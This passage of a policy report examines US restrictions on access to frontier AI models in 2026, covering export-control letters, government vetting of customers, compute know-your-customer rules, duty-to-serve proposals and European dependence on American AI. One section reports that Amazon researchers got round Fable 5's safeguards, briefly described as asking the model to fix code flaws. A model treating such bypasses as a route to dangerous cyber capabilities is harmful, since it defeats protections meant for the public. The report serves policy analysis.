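Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. A model's answer that explained how to build such a tool might be controlled technology, and the user would certainly have received it. But this theory would not cover most answers. To justify banning every answer to every foreigner, the government would need evidence that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous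 ones, which was the point in dispute.

Past practice also counts against the view that Commerce already had power over remote access. BIS had long advised that a company renting out computing capacity is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this guidance and notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new authority from Congress. The House passed the bill in January 2026.

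Commerce therefore had a strong claim to authority over weights but a doubtful one over ordinary use, which was most of what the letter stopped. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement a week later, which may have left the court with little reason to decide the question.

### What set off the letter

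Anthropic and the government agree that the dispute began with a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, published by Just Security, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concern to the White House. An official told Axios that somebody had bypassed Mythos's safeguards, but Anthropic said the model was Fable 5. Sacks's description suggests how the confusion arose, since he said the method broke through the guardrails separating the public model from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos.

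The two sides disagree about how serious this was. Sacks said the method made a cyber weapon usable, and that officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. In Sacks's account, reported by Tom's Hardware, Amodei refused and the government acted "reluctantly". According to IAPP, a senior White House official told Politico that officials had turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours to work with us".

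Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the demonstration it reviewed found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. The company also warned that if the government recalled every model with such a narrow weakness, developers would essentially have to stop releasing new ones.

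Independent experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, said almost nobody in his field believed there was a factual basis for the action (quoted in AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). Experts who find the evidence weak can still fault how Anthropic handled the warning, and a commentary in Lawfare accuses the company of having dismissed the government's concern.

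Part of the disagreement is about what the government should measure. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes an incremental-risk test, which considers whether a model adds much to what an attacker can already do with other tools, from a capability-based test, which considers only whether the model has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's reply about GPT-5.5 is strong under the incremental-risk test but irrelevant under the capability-based test. Hoefer sees a case for the capability-based test, since nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, but that test could cover nearly every frontier model. Under it, the government would have had to explain why it left GPT-5.5 alone.

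Other explanations have less support. Hoefer mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it through distillation. The report has a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue. Froman mentions a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission.

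Lutnick's letter does refer to foreign intelligence services. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report, says he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models. This supports the China story less than it seems to, because section 744.22 is about military-intelligence users, so Lutnick would probably have had to mention them whatever his reason for acting.

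If the China story is true, it is a good example of the government acting on intelligence that a provider lacked. In the better-supported account, a private company gave the warning after testing another company's product, and officials judged how much risk to accept. In that case, officials may still be the right people to make that judgement, but not because they had better information.

Some observers suspected a political motive, because Anthropic was already in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the letter, and Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict comparable models. Two weeks later, however, officials asked OpenAI to hold back its new model. Hostility to Anthropic is therefore less likely to explain the whole policy, although it might still explain why Anthropic received a legal order and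 OpenAI a request.

### How customers for GPT-5.6 were approved

OpenAI had planned to open its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on 26 June. Instead, at the administration's request, it offered them to a small group. AsiaOne reports that roughly 20 customers were approved for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, and that OpenAI did not name them. The Miami Herald reports that OpenAI agreed to have access approved one customer at a time.

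Reports differ on how much the government decided. According to AsiaOne, OpenAI said only customers approved by the Trump administration would have access. A Reuters report carried by TechCentral says OpenAI gave the authorities details of partners who had passed vetting, which could mean that officials merely received a list. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, evidently thought officials had a larger role. He said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

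OpenAI described the arrangement as a temporary step towards wider release and said it should not become the long-term default. The company said that Sol did not cross its threshold for cyber risk, but acknowledged that the model could pose unforeseen risks in combination with other tools. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

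The White House later rejected this description of its role. An official said that the administration does not approve releases and that "Decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies." This may be legally accurate, since there is no sign that OpenAI received a formal order. But the government had just taken two of Anthropic's models off the market, and the Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI must have taken note. A company in that position has good reason to think that refusing a request would hurt it, even if it can legally refuse.

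### Gold Eagle

The argument over who approves customers soon spread to Gold Eagle, a programme that the White House launched on 14 July. Gold Eagle is the "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" that the executive order had called for to coordinate the search for software flaws. Without coordination, a bank, a federal agency and an AI company that all scan the same open-source program may report the same flaw three times and miss another. The clearinghouse is meant to divide up the scanning, check the findings, and get patches for the most urgent flaws to the organisations that need them.

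In its announcement, the White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and prioritise reports of flaws, but did not mention approving customers for AI models. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that the programme coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them. It adds that officials had not said which agency would oversee daily operations or how they would protect sensitive data, though CyberScoop names the Treasury as the manager.

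Three days after the launch, CNBC reported a much larger role for the government. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report, which cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that the government now dictated which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies reportedly needed approval for the partners in their programmes for defenders, Glasswing and Daybreak. The White House denial quoted above was a response to this report.

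The order may explain part of the conflict, because one section provides for the clearinghouse and another provides for developers and officials to choose trusted partners together. Officials could therefore have been closely involved in choosing Anthropic's partners even if Gold Eagle had no formal power to choose them. CNBC's account is plausible given what happened with GPT-5.6, but it relies on anonymous sources, and the published documents support only the narrower description of the programme.

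### Rules and reviews as of December 2026

The voluntary review system that Trump ordered in June was ready by early August. Officials presented it to leading AI companies at the White House on 4 August, and Fortune (2026) reports that the companies present agreed to it. Companies that the White House did not invite could not find out what the system contained. The government has not published which models it covers, the threshold for inclusion or the list of trusted partners. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) says it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify.

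Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the order requires protection for developers' confidential information and intellectual property while the government has their models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests frontier models before release, under agreements with the main developers. Neither the order nor these agreements give the government a formal veto.

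In November, BIS issued a binding rule on computing power. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or certain other countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It is meant to reach customers such as a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia. WilmerHale says the rule appears to extend the bureau's authority from chip exports to chip rental, which BIS had previously treated as outside its control.

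The same rule formally removed model weights from the control list, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. By December 2026, the United States had a detailed public rule for rented computing power, but for access to models it had only an unpublished voluntary review and the power to send another letter like the one Anthropic received.

### The missing criteria and the missing appeal

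Many critics of the June decisions accepted that the government should have a role. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, complained that officials were choosing companies one at a time: "No law. No process. No oversight."

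Developers could not have known in advance what would trigger a restriction or how to end one. Officials gave different conditions for lifting the restrictions. The official who spoke to Axios wanted to wait until the government had strengthened its defences, while Sacks said that Anthropic only had to fix the bypass. When Lutnick lifted the restrictions, he cited Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks and to cooperate with the government, according to a Reuters report carried by DW. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* still could not establish which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

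There was some recourse, despite the complaint that there was no appeal. Anthropic could apply for a licence, and anyone with legal standing could sue, as Legion Legaltech did. But Anthropic had to apply to the department that had issued the order, and a lawsuit can easily take longer than the 18 days the restriction lasted. The voluntary system offers even less recourse, because the executive order creates no rights that a developer or customer could enforce in court. A security firm left off the list for GPT-5.6 might never have known that anyone had considered it.

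Secrecy also weakens the argument from democracy. Voters can punish a government for a bad decision only if they can find out what it decided and why, and foreign customers cannot vote in the United States. Congress did get some answers. An 18 June letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo questioned Lutnick about this new use of export controls. In July, according to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. By then, Commerce had already lifted the controls. The executive order at least requires the NSA director to consult other officials before designating a model.

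Officials have a reasonable argument for keeping some details secret. A public benchmark of attack skills could help attackers, and developers might train their models to pass it without making them safer. The startup founder Siméon Campos raised the second concern in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). These are reasons to withhold the test questions, but not to conceal which kinds of result lead to a restriction, how long a restriction may last or who will hear an objection. BIS did something similar in its November rule on chips, which published its thresholds and invited comments for 60 days.

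## The view that law should fix providers' duties to check and to serve

Supporters of a statutory approach want a legislature to settle in advance when a provider must refuse a customer and when it must not refuse one. Currently, a provider can rewrite its terms of service overnight, and in June 2026 Anthropic learned of a worldwide licence requirement from a letter that arrived on a Friday evening. Under a statute, companies and officials would apply published tests instead of judging customers one at a time. A customer who failed a test could find out which one and challenge the result.

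People who worry most about misuse want providers to have a duty to check who their large customers are and turn some of them away. Those who worry most about the providers' own power want a duty to serve, which would require a provider to accept anyone who meets the published conditions. The two duties can be combined, because a provider that has checked a customer thoroughly has less excuse for refusing it. In December 2026, US law contained a partial duty to check for computing power and no general duty to serve for cloud services or models.

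A law that binds every provider also protects the careful ones, which would otherwise lose customers to rivals with looser rules. The main drawback is that law changes slowly, so legislators would have to write tests that still make sense after several generations of chips and models, or let a regulator update them.

### Know-your-customer checks for computing power

American banks have long had to verify their customers' identities, find out who owns their corporate customers and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out AI chips.

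Their scheme would apply only above a threshold, defined as a total number of computing operations. They suggested starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, so that the scheme would cover only a handful of projects. A customer whose order exceeded the threshold, or whose purchases were gradually approaching it, would have to pass the checks before crossing it.

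The provider would collect the company's name, proof of incorporation and lists of directors. It would also identify the company's beneficial owners, whom the Treasury defines as people who own at least 25 per cent of a company or exercise substantial control over it. The provider would check this information against government registries. It would ask, in general terms, what the computing was for and whether the customer planned to rent any of it to others. The 25 per cent threshold is lower than the 50 per cent in Anthropic's ownership rule, but Egan and Heim would use it only to decide whom the provider must identify, not to refuse service.

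The provider would then report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Warning signs could include directors with ties to a country of concern, money from an unclear source, or a request for far more computing power than current leading models need. The provider could keep serving a reported customer unless another rule prohibited the sale. Egan and Heim suggested such a rule for companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that need special licences. Those companies would need a licence to rent computing power above the threshold.

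Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers. In their view, renting out computing power at least lets a provider measure a customer's use and end it. They also feared that a ban would push Chinese companies towards suppliers outside American control.

The scheme is narrow. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some small, specialised models raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons but need little computing power. They also focus on the development of models and mostly set aside their later use. An engineer who sends questions to a finished model through an API would not trigger a check, however dangerous the questions, so a duty to check model customers would need a separate law.

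### Securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer

In 2024, Heim and colleagues set out a wider range of tasks that compute providers could perform for a regulator. They compared a provider to an airline, which must have a security plan, keep passenger records, check identities and sometimes deny boarding.

As a securer, the provider protects its buildings and networks so that thieves cannot copy a customer's model. As a record keeper, it records who used how much computing power, which can help investigators trace a harmful model to a real company. As a verifier, it checks customers' identities and some of their claims, for instance that a training run stayed below a legal threshold. As an enforcer, it limits or cuts off computing power for customers who break the rules.

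More detailed claims are harder to verify. Some providers offer "confidential computing", which seals a customer's data so that even the provider cannot read it or inspect the work. Heim and colleagues hope that, with more research, the same technology could let a customer prove a particular fact, such as having run a required safety test, without revealing anything else.

Enforcement is likely to be the most contentious role because many compute providers also sell models. If the law let Google decide whether Anthropic had broken a safety rule, Google could shut down a competitor. Heim and colleagues expect limited effects on competition because their proposals concern only a few providers and very large customers, but those customers include the providers' closest rivals. Under a safer law, the regulator would decide whether a customer had broken the rules, and the provider would carry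 out the decision.

Heim and colleagues also want the rules to cover companies that train models in their own data centres. Otherwise, a company could avoid the checks by owning its chips, and the burden would fall mainly on developers that rent them.

### What a bill reveals about a training run

Suppose a customer carries out a training run of 10^26 operations. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used this figure as a threshold for reporting. Assume that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, and that the run achieves 40 per cent of this speed because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The computing time required is:

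10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

On 30,000 chips, this takes about 2,315 hours, or 96 days.

The provider can do this calculation in reverse. It knows which chips the customer rented and for how long, because it charges by the hour. Multiplying 69 million chip-hours by the chips' top speed gives 2.5 × 10^26 operations, the most the customer could have performed.

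The actual total depends on how efficiently the customer used the chips, which an hourly bill does not show. The customer would have performed 7.5 × 10^25 operations at 30 per cent of top speed, which is below the threshold, and 1.25 × 10^26 at 50 per cent, which is above it. The provider may have technical data that narrows the range. A law could also avoid the argument by assuming a fixed rate of use, or by setting the threshold in chip-hours for each type of chip.

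A provider can also get clues about a customer's purpose from the order. Egan and Heim suggest looking at the type of cluster, how its chips are connected and the number of chip-hours, which a customer would generally specify when ordering. A single cluster of 30,000 tightly connected chips running steadily for three months looks like training, whereas demand for a service that answers the public's questions would more often rise and fall during the day.

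None of this requires the provider to read the customer's code or data. But the bill cannot show whether the customer trained one large model or forty smaller ones, or what any of them can do. Customers can also split work among several providers, so no single provider sees the total. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to share information, and they ask the government to explain how competitors could do so without breaking antitrust law.

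The checks would also need enforcement. American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985.

### The 2024 proposal and the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained large models with potential uses in cyberattacks. Heim and colleagues wanted the government to extend record keeping and identity checks to American customers with very large training runs, since a domestic company can also produce a dangerous model.

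The reporting duty came from President Biden's 2023 order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The duty to identify customers was based on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, so Commerce could have kept that part of the proposal. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule, and if it did not, the proposal was still not binding in December 2026.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). The terms would have depended on the destination, the amount of computing power and the security measures that the recipient accepted. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule but did not formally rescind it until November 2026. According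 to Morrison Foerster, companies were unsure during those eighteen months whether parts of the rule that restated older guidance still applied. Two technical provisions survived the rescission, one of which extends US controls worldwide to chips made abroad with American technology.

### The November 2026 rule as a duty to check

The closest thing to a KYC law for AI computing is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule on rented computing power. It covers customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule requires a licence when an overseas data centre gives these customers access to chips with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of computing capacity.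 The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100s.

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia orders chips and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a software firm in Singapore. The exporter must find out whether the data centre has checked who owns its customers. If the software firm has a parent company in Shenzhen, the sale needs a licence. The sale also needs a licence if the firm is independent but passes the computing power on to a Chinese company, because the rule covers indirect access. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that exporters must keep records of these checks.

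WilmerHale reads the rule as presuming that the exporter knows of a violation if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information. The National Law Review article describes the missing information as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before going ahead. On either reading, shipping the chips without that information would be unwise.

The rule's threshold is much lower than Egan and Heim's, and it is based on the capacity available to the customer rather than the operations performed. With 750 H100s, the training run in the earlier example would take more than ten years. The rule also applies to customers based on where they or their parent companies are headquartered, while Egan and Heim would have restricted only named companies. The main exemption is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

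In other respects, the rule requires less checking than Egan and Heim proposed. It covers data centres outside the United States, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia appears to fall outside it. It also does not require anyone to report a huge training run by an American or Brazilian company. The rule is a way to enforce export controls, and it gives the government little general knowledge of who is training powerful models.

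ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* cites a CNBC report that Nvidia would not sell to customers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. A data centre with 2,000 H100s could rent 800 of them, or 40 per cent, to Chinese companies and pass Nvidia's test. But it would exceed the government's threshold, which depends on the amount of computing power rather than the share.

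### Published rules and official discretion

The November rule has published thresholds but still leaves much to officials' discretion. They will review licence applications case by case and can impose the licence requirement on individual companies through new is-informed letters. Data centres that already supplied large amounts of computing power to the covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise, they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify the prohibition that such a licence would exempt them from.

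The rule also reinterprets a requirement, in force since 2023, that exporters get a licence to send advanced chips abroad "for an entity" headquartered in China. Many companies took this to cover chips that a Chinese company would own or receive, but not chips whose computing power it would rent. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports, with some sarcasm, that the bureau now says the 2023 wording covered rental all along. WilmerHale describes a narrower version of the claim, in which the old rule applied if a Chinese company bought the chips or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. The bureau wants companies that broke the rule to report themselves.

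This is a serious fault in a system meant to tell companies their duties in advance. The bureau may have a reasonable argument about the wording of the 2023 rule. But it had advised for years that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and a cloud company that relied on this advice now has to worry about contracts it signed in 2024.

Officials also decide how vigorously to enforce a rule. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a New York Times report on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer. According to the report, Commerce agents spent months investigating the company for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23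 November 2026.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The bureau may also have lacked the power to issue parts of the November rule. The Export Control Reform Act gives it authority over exports and re-exports of goods and technology, and over their transfer within a foreign country. Shipping a chip is plausibly an export, but it is less clear that a data centre in Malaysia exports anything when the chip stays where it is and the operator changes customers. The bureau argues that a change from a permitted to a prohibited use counts as a transfer.

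The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of this question. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) explains that the bill would let the bureau regulate remote access to controlled items, issue licences for it and punish violations. Two Republicans and two Democrats sponsored a Senate version, but the Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November.

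Similar provisions may become law by another route. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that in early December congressional leaders agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill, which both chambers still had to pass. The act would stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres. Reports differ on how strict it would be. Eastland describes a ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a revised text that would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips and remote access to them.

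If the Remote Access Security Act does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House and Senate that Democrats control.

Either measure would strengthen the legal basis for controls, but they differ in a way that matters to supporters of the statutory view. The Remote Access Security Act mainly gives officials a new power. Commerce would still choose the thresholds and decide on licences, much as supporters of government control would want. A ban written into the AI Overwatch Act would leave officials less choice. As reported, neither measure would give customers who pass the checks a right to service.

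### What a duty to serve would involve

Railways and telephone companies have long had such duties as common carriers, businesses that offer to carry goods, people or messages for the public. The US Communications Act of 1934 required telephone companies to provide service on reasonable request, publish their prices and avoid discriminating unreasonably between customers. They also needed permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before withdrawing service from a community, and customers could complain to the commission about unfair treatment. Public utilities, such as electricity networks, usually have similar duties, and a regulator often sets their prices.

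OpenAI's dispute with Cursor, the programming tool that SpaceX bought, shows what such rules could change. Under a non-discrimination rule, OpenAI could not have withheld its Astra model from Cursor just because a rival owned Cursor. It could still have banned Cursor from using the model's answers to train a competing model, if it imposed the same condition on similar customers. Published prices would have let Cursor see whether OpenAI was charging it more than others. A notice rule would have set a minimum period before a cut-off, instead of the roughly eleven weeks that OpenAI chose under its contract. Cursor could also have asked a regulator to decide whether SpaceX's past conduct justified ending the service.

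The usual reason for imposing such duties is that customers depend on their providers. A customer that has built its products around one cloud company may need months to leave, and the cloud company may compete with it in the meantime. The European Commission's 1997 ruling against SWIFT rested on similar reasoning.

A duty to serve could also protect providers from informal government pressure. If the law had required OpenAI to serve every customer who met published conditions, the company could have answered the administration's request to limit GPT-5.6 by saying that it had no right to turn qualified customers away. Officials would then have needed a legal order, which a court could review.

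### Why cloud services are the stronger case

The argument from dependence is stronger for cloud services than for models. New data centres take years to build, and moving large amounts of data is slow and expensive. Many customers can switch models much faster, and on Akimitsu's figures the market for frontier models is not highly concentrated. Utility rules for models might therefore protect customers from a problem that competition already limits. A duty to serve would make more sense for a model with no close substitute, such as Mythos Preview in April 2026, though a law would need a way to identify such a model and to end the duty when rivals caught up.

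Computing power is also scarce. An electricity company must generally plan enough capacity for the customers in its area, but a cloud company may have no spare chips when a new customer arrives. A duty to serve could require the company to run a fair queue without putting its own AI division first, but it could not produce more chips. Even a fair queue would be a large intrusion, because cloud companies build much of their capacity for their own products and for customers who sign contracts years in advance.

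Publishing prices can have drawbacks. In the 1990s, the FCC stopped requiring long-distance telephone companies to file their prices, partly because public price lists can help competitors coordinate to keep prices high. For cloud services, giving a regulator the contracts in confidence may be enough. The law would also have to say whether providers could offer discounts to groups such as hospitals and water companies, since a strict equal-treatment rule might forbid such discounts.

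A duty to serve is also harder to apply to AI models than to telephone companies, because a model writes its own answers rather than carrying other people's messages. A duty to accept a customer therefore should not include a duty to answer every question. For example, a locksmith can have a right to an account, but the provider can still refuse to tell him how to break into a particular house.

In the United States, such duties would almost certainly need an act of Congress. In January 2025, a federal appeals court ruled that the FCC could not apply common-carrier rules to broadband companies, because the part of the Communications Act that allows such rules did not cover their service. Cloud computing or AI models would be even harder to fit into that law, which was written for telephones.

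### Where the duties conflict

The duties to serve and to refuse conflict most clearly when a customer who otherwise has a right to service appears on a government blacklist. The duty to refuse has to prevail, or the blacklist would be useless. SWIFT has been subject to both duties. Fifteen years after the European Commission made it widen access, EU sanctions law required it to disconnect Iranian banks. The EU named the banks publicly, so SWIFT did not have to judge them itself.

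The law can require a company to provide a service even when it is dangerous. In 2009, the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates American railways, ruled that Union Pacific had to quote prices for carrying chlorine, a poisonous gas, over long distances, although the railway argued that the buyers could get it closer to home. Union Pacific had to follow safety rules when carrying the chlorine, but it could not simply refuse the business. A legislature could similarly set strict conditions for access to a powerful cyber model and give any security firm that met them a right to service.

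Cases of suspicion are harder. Suppose a provider sees a customer scanning the networks of twenty companies. The customer may be a criminal or a security firm that the companies hired. Requiring several weeks' notice before any suspension would be absurd here. The law could let the provider suspend the account at once, then require it to give reasons and restore the service within a few days unless a regulator agreed to a longer suspension. An innocent security firm might lose a contract in that time, so the law could entitle it to compensation if the provider had acted carelessly.

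Anthropic's policy would exclude a Chinese-owned games studio in Canada because of its ownership, although the November rule would not stop the studio from renting a few dozen chips. Under a duty to serve, Anthropic would have to accept the studio unless Congress added ownership to the legal grounds for refusal. Some people would see this as a dangerous loss of caution, but if Chinese ownership is a good enough reason to refuse a company everywhere, a legislature can write that rule and apply it to all providers.

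Providers would also want to remain free to refuse some uses on grounds of conscience. A strict duty to serve could have forced Microsoft to go on supplying the Israeli military unit. The law could permit refusals that follow from a published restriction on use that the provider applies to every customer. Legislators would then have to decide whether the provider could enforce such restrictions against its own government, or whether defence work should have separate rules.

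### One statute with both duties

European banking law already combines a duty to serve with a duty to refuse. The EU's 2014 Payment Accounts Directive gives people who live legally in the EU a right to a basic bank account. It also requires banks to refuse an account if opening it would break the rules against money laundering. The bank must give the applicant the specific reason in writing and explain how to complain, unless doing so would harm national security or efforts against money laundering.

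A law could require compute providers to check the identity and ownership of customers whose computing use exceeds a threshold. A provider would have to refuse customers whom the law prohibited and serve the rest on published terms if it had capacity. It would have to decide within a fixed time, and a regulator outside the export-control agency would hear complaints. A similar law could cover model providers, but its checks would need to depend on the capabilities a customer wanted, because a threshold such as 10^26 operations has little relevance to someone who sends a few hundred questions a day.

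Legislators would have to balance the penalties for breaching the two duties. If a provider faces a huge fine for serving a prohibited customer and nothing for turning away a legitimate one, it will refuse doubtful customers even if the law requires it to serve them. Legislators could protect a provider that carries out the required checks honestly but is deceived by a forged document. They could also penalize providers that refuse a customer without a legal ground.

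Secret evidence is harder to handle. An intelligence agency may know that a customer is a front for a foreign army but be unable to tell the provider or the customer how it knows. The American no-fly list raised a similar issue, and in 2014 a federal court in Oregon ruled the government's appeal procedure unconstitutional because it did not tell travellers whether they were on the list or why. For AI services, a judge with security clearance could examine the evidence and give the customer an unclassified summary. Foreign customers with few ties to the United States might have no constitutional right to such a hearing, so the statute would have to grant one.

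## The view that governments should depend less on foreign providers

People who want governments to depend less on foreign providers expect that someone will eventually cut off a service, whether or not the reasons are good. They care more about how much damage the cutoff does than about who decides on it. A US law could entitle foreign customers to a hearing, but a later Congress could repeal it.

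Suppose a European grid company uses an American model to find flaws in its control software, and a US order forces the provider to withdraw it overnight. The company had no part in the dispute behind the order and can do nothing to end it. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that ordinary plans for supplier failure do not cover this case, because the provider is still operating normally but the law forbids it to serve the company. The company loses a defence, while attackers may go on using models they have downloaded or rented through false accounts.

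Promises of continued service help least in a crisis. If US officials believed that a model was helping a hostile army, they would have to weigh their promise to Europe against the safety of their own networks, and would probably put their networks first. A provider's promise is weaker still, because a contract does not excuse a company from an export order.

### The International Criminal Court and Microsoft

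A dispute over the email account of Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, had already alarmed European officials in 2025. That February, President Trump ordered sanctions against the court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The sanctions named Khan. In May, the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

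Microsoft said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. It acknowledged that a sanctioned official had been disconnected after discussions with the court, but did not say who disconnected him. Both statements can be true, since the court could keep its contract while one official lost his account.

In October 2025, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the International Criminal Court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company that the German government owns. The court confirmed the plan. It could switch because open-source software can handle letters and calendars about as well as Microsoft's, but someone who relies on the best AI model may have no equivalent to switch to.

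In April 2025, before the email story broke, Microsoft promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, describes the pledge as an effort to reassure Brussels after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs. The pledge concerns Microsoft's European cloud as a whole, so it might not have helped an individual official under sanctions.

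### What allied leaders said in June 2026

The US order of June 2026, after which Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, made dependence on American AI a leading political issue in Europe. Many politicians called the order a "kill switch". Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* lists French politicians who treated it as proof of dependence, from Jordan Bardella on the far right to Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the left. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes the British MP Al Carns complaining that British hospitals had been piloting Fable 5. The model had been on sale for only a few days, so few hospitals can have relied on it.

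Organisations that used Mythos 5 for defence had more to lose. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* says about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries had access to it, including operators of energy, water, health and telecoms services. Citing the Financial Times, it names France, Germany, Japan and India among the countries. Organisations that still had the older Mythos Preview presumably lost less.

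Leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in Evian, France, the following week. Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, says President Emmanuel Macron welcomed American recognition of the dangers but called the response "strictly nationalist". He warned that American AI companies would lose value if someone could switch off their services. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, raised similar concerns.

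Several delegations asked the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, about a "trusted partner" status that could cover countries and companies. The summit ended without an agreement. Macron told reporters that he had pleaded forcefully for access, but RUSI says that the leaders' meeting with AI executives did not touch on the order. He may have made his plea elsewhere at the summit.

### Money, laws and access since the cut-off

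Macron also promised more money for French AI companies, but the report of his remarks gives no amount. Most of the large programmes in Europe and Asia began before the order. The European Union's InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion, much of it from private investors, and to build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Britain's Sovereign AI Unit began a £500 million investment phase in April 2026. A British hardware plan published in June is worth £1.1 billion, including £750 million for a supercomputer planned for 2030.

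According to Singh and Sengupta's *Sovereign AI* (2025), India had already launched a national AI programme worth about $1.14 billion. Japan was investing in domestic models and computing power as a fallback. These figures are mostly budgets and targets, and governments have spent only part of the money.

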